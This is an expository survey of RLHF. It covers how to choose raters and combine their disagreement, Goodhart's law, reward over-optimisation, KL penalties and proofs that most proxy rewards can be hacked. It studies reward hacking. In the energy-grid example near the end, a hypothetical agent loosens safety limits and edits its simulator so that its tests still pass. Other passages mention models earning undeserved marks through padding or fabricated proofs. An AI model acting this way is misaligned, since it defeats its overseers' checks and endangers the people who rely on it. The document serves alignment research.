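Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make clear what they want raters' judgments for. He distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might. Each role calls for a different way of choosing raters and of reading a split vote:

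| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do with a vote of 61 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Treat the disagreement as noise, and overrule the majority if it is wrong by the developers' standard |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Follow the majority, if the judges are independent and reliable enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the percentages, since the division of opinion is the finding |
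| Authority | A random, representative group | Apply a fair decision procedure, which may or may not be majority rule |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI tended to turn down prospective raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening is sensible if raters stand in for the researchers, but it would defeat the purpose if they were meant to represent the public, because it removes people for holding different views. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are judging facts, but Coyne advises against using it as a test when the aim is to represent a divided population.

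Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this instruction leaves unclear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. If raters interpret the job differently, their interpretation becomes another hidden context.

Coyne recommends collecting judgments separately for each quality. Experts could check a drug dose, a representative sample of people could judge whether a phrase is offensive, and the company could decide how cheerful its chatbot should sound. This would avoid applying one pooling rule to every kind of question. Coyne acknowledges that it does not settle how much each quality should count when qualities conflict. That decision also needs someone with the knowledge or authority to make it.

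### Modelling the disagreement

Pluralists reply that developers can avoid averaging disagreement away. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores, with a wide range where hidden context matters. They tested it on HH-RLHF using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32.1% of cases, but in only 13.4% when the team used a score near the bottom of each response's range. That version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

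This caution makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would work badly for the eulogies, where it could favour a bland draft over both the candid and the warm one. Other methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, keep groups separate. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each cluster of raters, then trains the system to do as well as possible for the cluster it serves worst.

A developer can also give different people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to train one policy that uses a user's group memberships, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, the policy achieves the bound D within every group the developer specified in advance. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

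The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, generating one comparison per person from the ratings. For the group each approach served worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, and 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally often without any training. Training on the pooled comparisons raised average welfare but made several groups worse off. The researchers chose the groups partly using some of the ratings, so the method's advantage may be smaller where developers know less about who disagrees.

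The method needs to know which groups a user belongs to, and Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* discusses the resulting tension between personalisation and privacy. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that personalisation cannot improve the worst case if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences. Separate answers do not solve factual disagreements either, since two groups that believe different drug doses are safe should still get the same answer.

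Some preferences are about what other people receive. A person who wants chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is not satisfied when only their own chatbot refuses, so developers still need a common rule. The Stanford chapter describes one possible model, Community Notes, which adds a note to a social media post when people who usually disagree rate the note as helpful. Community Notes can leave a post without a note if none has that support, but a chatbot has to respond to a request somehow, and refusing would favour people who don't want the information available over people who do.

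## What happens when a noisy reward is optimised

Even with well-chosen raters and a fair way to combine their judgments, a reward model will make errors. Some responses will score higher than they should, and training makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not they deserve their scores. Researchers call this score the "proxy reward" and the standard it stands for the "true reward". Mild optimisation of the proxy usually increases the true reward too, but stronger optimisation can undo the gains, depending on how common very large errors are and which responses have them.

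### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

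- In regressional Goodhart, choosing the options that score highest on an imperfect proxy also favours options with errors in their favour.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual options for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the proxy and thereby breaks the causal connection that made it track the goal.
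- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they can occur in Best-of-N.

### When errors are normally distributed

Suppose a response has a true value V, and the reward model gives it the score V + X, where X is the error. V and X are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes equally, on average, to any given total. For a response with a score of u,

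expected value = u/2

If the error has variance s² instead of 1, the expected value is u/(1 + s²).

Under these assumptions, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 and an average value of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The average score is always twice the average value, but choosing from more responses still produces a better one on average.

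*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In this example, the correction halves every score, which makes the predictions accurate but leaves the same response ranked first. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If response A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, its expected value is 1.5. If response B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, its expected value is 1.6, so B is the better choice. To make this correction, a developer has to know which scores are less reliable.

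### When very large errors are more common

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. If the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score may reflect a large error rather than a good response.

If a response scores 10 and its value and error are both standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. The result changes if the value is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The error then exceeds 10 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while value and error both exceed 5 with a probability of about 2 in a billion. Nearly all responses that score above 10 therefore do so because of error, and their average value is close to that of a response picked at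 random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that value and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one), and that value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these conditions, the expected value of responses that score above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead light enough and value has no upper limit, this expected value grows without limit.

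Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive what happens to Best-of-N when true value has an upper limit:

| Errors | True value of the chosen response as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the highest possible value |
| Laplace (the tail falls exponentially) | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Rises at first, then returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for poor responses | Can fall below the average |

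El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had found a similar dependence on the tail. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless and a strong one when it is harmful. For errors with thick tails, they suggest that a developer who selects on a measure should not keep a smaller fraction of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1%, which is roughly what Best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be much too strict, however. In one of their simulations, goal and error both followed power laws (a type of heavy-tailed distribution), and the rule put the limit at one option in 256. Harm began only at about one in four million.

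Most of these results assume that errors are independent of value. The last row of the table covers cases where they are not, and there even normally distributed errors can be harmful. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a value of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half are bad, with a value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. A good response outscores a bad one 62% of the time. But a bad response is about 79,000 times as likely as a good one to score above 6, so when N is large, the highest-scoring response is almost always bad. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, Best-of-N failed even though the scores ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

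El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which increasingly strict selection on a measure drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are thicker where the goal's value is lower. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also develops a formal account that does not assume the errors are independent of the goal.

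### Why a KL penalty may not prevent this

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which developers rely on to limit the effect of reward errors, can fail completely. Their theorem applies when the reward depends only on the finished text and has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base policy. For any target M and any ε above zero, some policy then has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

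The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average reward, since each scores more than t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(t))

where P(t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises. With a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the cost increases. For c = 10, the KL divergence is:

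| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | If P(t) = 1/t³ | If rewards are standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 5,000,000 |

At t = 1,000,000, the policy differs from the base policy in only one response in 100,000, so users would hardly notice any change. But that one response scores so highly that it raises the average reward by at least 10. If true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the base policy can't be much better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no gain in true value.

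The same heavy tail in the reward also means the training objective has no exact solution. The normalising constant Z is the base policy's average of exp(β × r), which is infinite for every positive β. For any policy, another therefore scores higher on the objective.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both grow in practice, which could still allow value to increase. They also prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then the expected value under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. The first theorem is still relevant if those rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very high scores.

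### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the foundational measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised responses against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

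The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted well:

Best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The Best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

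In both methods, b fell as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger one could withstand more optimisation. A larger policy did not make the problem worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than Best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

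Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are far too long. Kwa and colleagues also think the decline occurs because error and value are dependent, since the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

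Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the curve used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to results from direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation.

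Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple formula for the effect of more preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not find. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that Best-of-N reached grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Squaring M, for example from 600 comparisons to 360,000, raises √log M by 41%.

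For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In all the results, gains slow sharply as data accumulate. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which fits Wu's finding that selection still helped at every rate of random label-flipping below 50%.

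### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model but not the gold reward, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A developer without a gold model can't tell when to stop. Under Aouad and colleagues' theory, the permitted KL divergence should grow like the logarithm of the amount of data, M, so doubling the data would allow about 0.7 more. The theory gives no absolute limit unless the developer also knows how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

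Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. Over k rounds of retraining, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of b × d × log k if a and b stay the same from round to round, an assumption the researchers did not test. Retraining would reduce the part of the error that grows with distance, but not the regressional part.

Another remedy is to use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. In the earlier example with normal errors, half of an extreme score reflects value. Averaging four models with independent errors raises this to 80%. However, models trained on the same labels will share some errors. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging four models gives 62%, and no number of models can exceed 67%. According to the title of a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, cited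 by Aouad and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward without achieving the intended result.

A different penalty can penalise rare, extreme responses more heavily. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compare the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average, over the base policy's responses, of the squared ratio of the new probability to the old one, minus one. The KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its reward, while the chi-squared penalty multiplies it by an amount proportional to the reward. With β = 1, raising a reward from 1 to 10 increases the exponential multiplier about 8,100-fold and the proportional one tenfold.

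Penalising chi-squared divergence blocks the construction in Kwa and colleagues' proof in the example where P(t) = 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. The penalty would not block the construction for every heavy tail, because if P(t) falls more slowly than 1/t², the chi-squared divergence also shrinks to zero as t grows.

The stronger penalty can also discard good responses when high scores are reliable. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate the shape of the reward's tail for each prompt and choose a rule between the two. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests. But their method measures the distribution of scores, not of errors, and a high score may be correct. They also use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many responses score near a fixed maximum, which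 is not how Kwa and colleagues use the term.

Hedged selection makes Best-of-N less dependent on a single score. A common version, soft Best-of-N, picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). In a synthetic test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy reward differed from the true reward only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With the best β, soft Best-of-N produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N once N reached about 50.

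Finding that value of β may be difficult. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection in models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and four values of β. No value was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error, and the improvement was modest.

Some developers limit the range of the reward. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards may receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Best-of-N, compressing the scores without changing their order has no effect, because the same response still comes first.

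For Best-of-N, Gui and colleagues instead recommend checking the top of the ranking and setting a maximum N. Standard tests of reward models average over all responses, but at N = 64 the chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. The developer needs a sample with known correct answers, and uses half of it to check whether the highest-scoring responses are worse than average and to choose a limit on N, then the other half to test whether the limit helps. This audit was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help.

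*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that developers should both limit optimisation and change the reward. Limiting optimisation does not make an unreliable reward reliable, and a model optimised strongly enough can still exploit a changed reward.

### Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The larger model's rewards for the chatbot texts were approximately normal. The distribution of its rewards for the random sequences was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

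The researchers also used an automated search to find texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and would raise the average reward by only about 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, an extreme reward at a small KL divergence.

These tests measured rewards, not errors, although a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error. They also cannot rule out rare extremes. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of responses has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so no finite sample can guarantee what happens at a larger N. A defect in one response per million would probably not appear among 16,000 texts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates changed with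 the definition of the tail.

More recent studies compare reward models' scores with checks by a program or an answer key. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, no reward model that saw both question and answer showed a clear decline in accuracy. One model did decline when it saw only the answer, with accuracy peaking at 4 answers per problem and falling six percentage points by 256. This decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed to it.

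*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested six reward models from the top ranks of a public benchmark. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the spread of scores suggested that incorrect responses may dominate among the very highest scores. Declines in performance were especially frequent with one of the six models.

The evidence therefore gives little support for the claim that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors, but it does not show that they are safe to optimise without limit. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed can occur without heavy tails if errors are larger or more favourable on poor responses. Developers would learn more from examining which responses receive the highest scores than from estimating the shape of the tail alone.

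### What a gold model can test

In experiments with a gold reward model, all the assumptions that preference training makes about people are true by construction. The gold model gives each response a single score, which is settled before any comparison is made and never changes, and these scores rank every pair of responses. The gold reward still falls when a developer optimises an imperfect copy of it. Over-optimisation would therefore remain an objection even if all the psychological and philosophical ones failed.

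For the same reason, these experiments cannot show whether preferences are the right target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work on inferring preferences as an example. If the labels leave out something people value, or favour responses that agree with the rater, a gold model trained on them would reproduce the fault.

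Extending the earlier example shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose the proxy reward is V + L + X, where V is what people value, L is the error in their labels and X is the error in learning those labels. All three are independent normal variables with the same variance. The experiment measures the gold reward, V + L, which accounts for two-thirds of an extreme proxy score. Unlimited data would remove X, and the experiment would then show no over-optimisation, even though only half of the score would reflect V.

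Checking mathematics answers or running code avoids this problem, because correctness does not depend on a preference model, but these checks cannot assess the quality of a eulogy. Asking people to judge the optimised responses would at least show whether the decline appears in human preferences, a test that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. But if the same kind of raters judged them under the same conditions, L would still be part of the standard.

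## What happens when a reward leaves something out

A reward can measure something without error and still mislead training if it leaves out other things people value. Suppose a chatbot has 100 words to answer a medical question. It spends *a* words explaining the likely cause and *b* words telling the user when to see a doctor. The first few words on each topic help most, so we can model the answer's value as √*a* + √*b*, but the reward counts only *a*.

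| Words on the cause (a) | Words on seeing a doctor (b) | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Raising the reward improves the answer until a = 50. After that, each word moved to the cause lowers the answer's overall quality, and beyond a = 80 it is worse than it was before training. More labels would not help, because the reward already measures a exactly.

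Preference data can have similar gaps. A rater comparing two answers sees the text but not whether the user later went to a doctor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a reward as a compressed version of a richer objective, so different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Training on those scores would not favour the valid proof, and may favour the fabricated one if it is easier to produce.

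### When qualities compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions such a decline is unavoidable. In their model, a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes, and it raises the proxy as far as possible. The theorem has three main conditions:

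- The attributes share limited resources, so raising one indefinitely means lowering another.
- For any level of utility u, the possible states at least that good form a bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the second condition if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed for another unit of an attribute never approach zero. The utility gained per unit of resources then shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. When all the conditions hold, optimising a fixed proxy eventually pushes utility to or below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

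To see why, choose a utility level u. The states with at least that much utility form a bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. Higher proxy scores are therefore possible, but only in states with utility below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in one of those states.

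In the medical example, b cannot fall below zero, so the value never drops below 10. Harm can grow without limit only if the reward omits an attribute that can keep getting worse.

Returns can also diminish because each further gain uses more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content feed whose utility is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and effect on community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can total at most 100, so each extra point of an attribute uses up more of that 100 than the last. Suppose the feed starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and weights them equally, optimising it can first raise utility to 20, with 5 points for each attribute. Utility then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

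Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI and argues that the problem grows as systems gain tools. If each pair of tools can cause its own problems, 10 tools create 45 pairs and 100 tools create 4,950, while developers may add only a fixed number of checks per tool. The paper assumes this combinatorial growth, however. Many pairs may create no new problem, and one check may cover many pairs.

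### Repairing an incomplete reward

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, which makes any gain in the proxy a real gain. But if the medical answer already uses all 100 words, holding b at 80 also holds a at 20, so the remedy prevents the harm only by preventing any change.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it counts whatever is most valuable at the margin. At a = 20, one more word on the cause adds about 0.11 to the value of the answer and one more word on seeing a doctor about 0.06, so the reward should count a. At a = 50 the two gains are equal, and the person should stop the robot. This method guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and leaves the person able to change the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny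 gain in a, and the best guarantee against that is to switch it off immediately.

The two remedies can be combined so that the proxy counts the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, the robot keeps all others fixed, and the person updates the proxy as these values change. In theory, this process converges on the best possible state, but the person must know the marginal value of every attribute, including those the current proxy omits. The remedies are therefore suited to attributes that people know about but cannot all put into one reward, and don't help with an attribute that nobody has thought of.

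Developers increasingly write rewards as rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Developers can add a missing criterion once they notice its absence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when systems trained on rubrics face unfamiliar tasks, their performance rises and then falls, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step. This may make exploiting any one criterion less rewarding, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

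Some rubric failures come from the judge rather than from an omission in the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) found judges giving high marks for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content was missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gained undeserved marks by adding long evaluations of their own answers. A better judge could correct these errors, but it would still miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

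### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

Some omissions are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies could never mislead an optimiser. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

average reward of π is higher under the first reward and lower under the second

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. One reward may still treat two policies as equal when the other ranks them.

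Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each room. A proxy reward that omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed in advance, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which are worth more together.

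The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens to almost every proxy. If a system can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Language models normally use stochastic policies.

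A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later actions usually counting for less. Its average reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further along that direction score higher. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change to a policy will raise its score on one and lower its score on the other. When the angle between the rewards is θ degrees, a fraction θ/180 of all directions of change have this effect. The fraction is about 6% at 10 degrees and reaches zero only when the rewards point the same way.

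The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or that act almost deterministically. These sets still contain every small variation on some policy, so they include the change that separates the two rewards. A finite set of policies has gaps, so it is possible to change a reward slightly without reversing any ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always allows a nontrivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only keep the policies' order along the line, reverse it or rank them all equally.

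A developer can know that a safe proxy exists without knowing which one it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable for only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This guarantee about the final result is useful, but it does not cover the policies that training passes through.

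*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also relaxes the definition, for systems that plan using predictions of how the world will respond. Even with a correct reward, imperfect predictions can lead such a system to rank two policies the wrong way round. The paper proposes ignoring small reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and no predicted probability is wrong by more than δ, then no reversal larger than ε can occur when the planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is 100 steps, and raising it to 1,000 would require predictions 100 times as accurate.

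### Where the true reward turns down

A hackable proxy may still be useful for part of training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain when the true reward begins to fall. The visit counts that a system can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until training reaches one of the sides. Training must then turn and move along that side, where the true reward may fall.

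Optimising a proxy can first raise the true value and then lower it, even without diminishing returns. Suppose a and b are each worth 1 point per unit, the proxy counts only a, and limited resources mean that 2a + b cannot exceed 100. Training starts at a = 20 and b = 20. Raising a to 40 reaches the limit and increases the true value, a + b, from 40 to 60. After that, each further unit of a means giving up two units of b. By the time b reaches zero, the proxy has risen from 40 to 50, but the true value has fallen from 60 to 50.

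Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before any decline. The developer chooses θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the vector has length 1, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.45 after it, so the rule stops training at a = 40, where the true value peaks. A developer who wrongly set the limit at 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.34 and keep training while the true value fell.

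The rule can also stop too early. If b were worth only 0.3 points per unit, the true value would rise from 46 to 50 after the turn, and a developer using the 45-degree limit would miss that gain. In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The main difficulty is finding a valid limit on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and amount of data, or from an expensive check such as expert judgment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the turning point in advance, because the proxy can go wrong on any quality it leaves out. It therefore recommends restricting optimisation as a matter of principle. Experts who check only the qualities they have thought of would underestimate the angle for the same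 reason.

Developers who can measure the true reward during training may not need to predict when it will start to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that the true reward changes direction at most once for some methods in which a single setting controls the strength of optimisation. If the reward has risen and begun to fall, stronger optimisation will not raise it again. Karwowski and colleagues' more general account offers no such guarantee, because training may turn at several edges.

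### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward that depends only on outcomes must contain to be safe to give to a very capable agent. In one of their examples, an agent manages software for an energy grid and gets a reward for fewer power cuts and for passing simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, but the reward leaves out the protection they provide. The agent therefore loosens the safety limits that trigger the shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

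They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of an uninformed policy, which is too incompetent to do much harm. The lower one is the value a capable agent produces by maximising an arbitrary reward. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold moves further above the lower baseline.

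If the threshold is 0.5, the lower figure in D is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be vastly larger, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. One choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF fall far short of even the minimum. But comparisons need not supply all the information, because a language model also learns about people's values from ordinary text.

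Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second version lets an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. An agent that understood why people want protection from blackouts could apply that reason to very different situations, so the bound might not hold for it. More hopefully, Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however low the limit on the information a proxy may carry, some proxy improves on the uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough.

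### How often omissions cause harm

A proof that a proxy reward can mislead training is little guide to how often it will. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their definition of hackability counts disagreements in both directions, including policies that earn a low proxy reward but a high true one. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy doesn't reward that.

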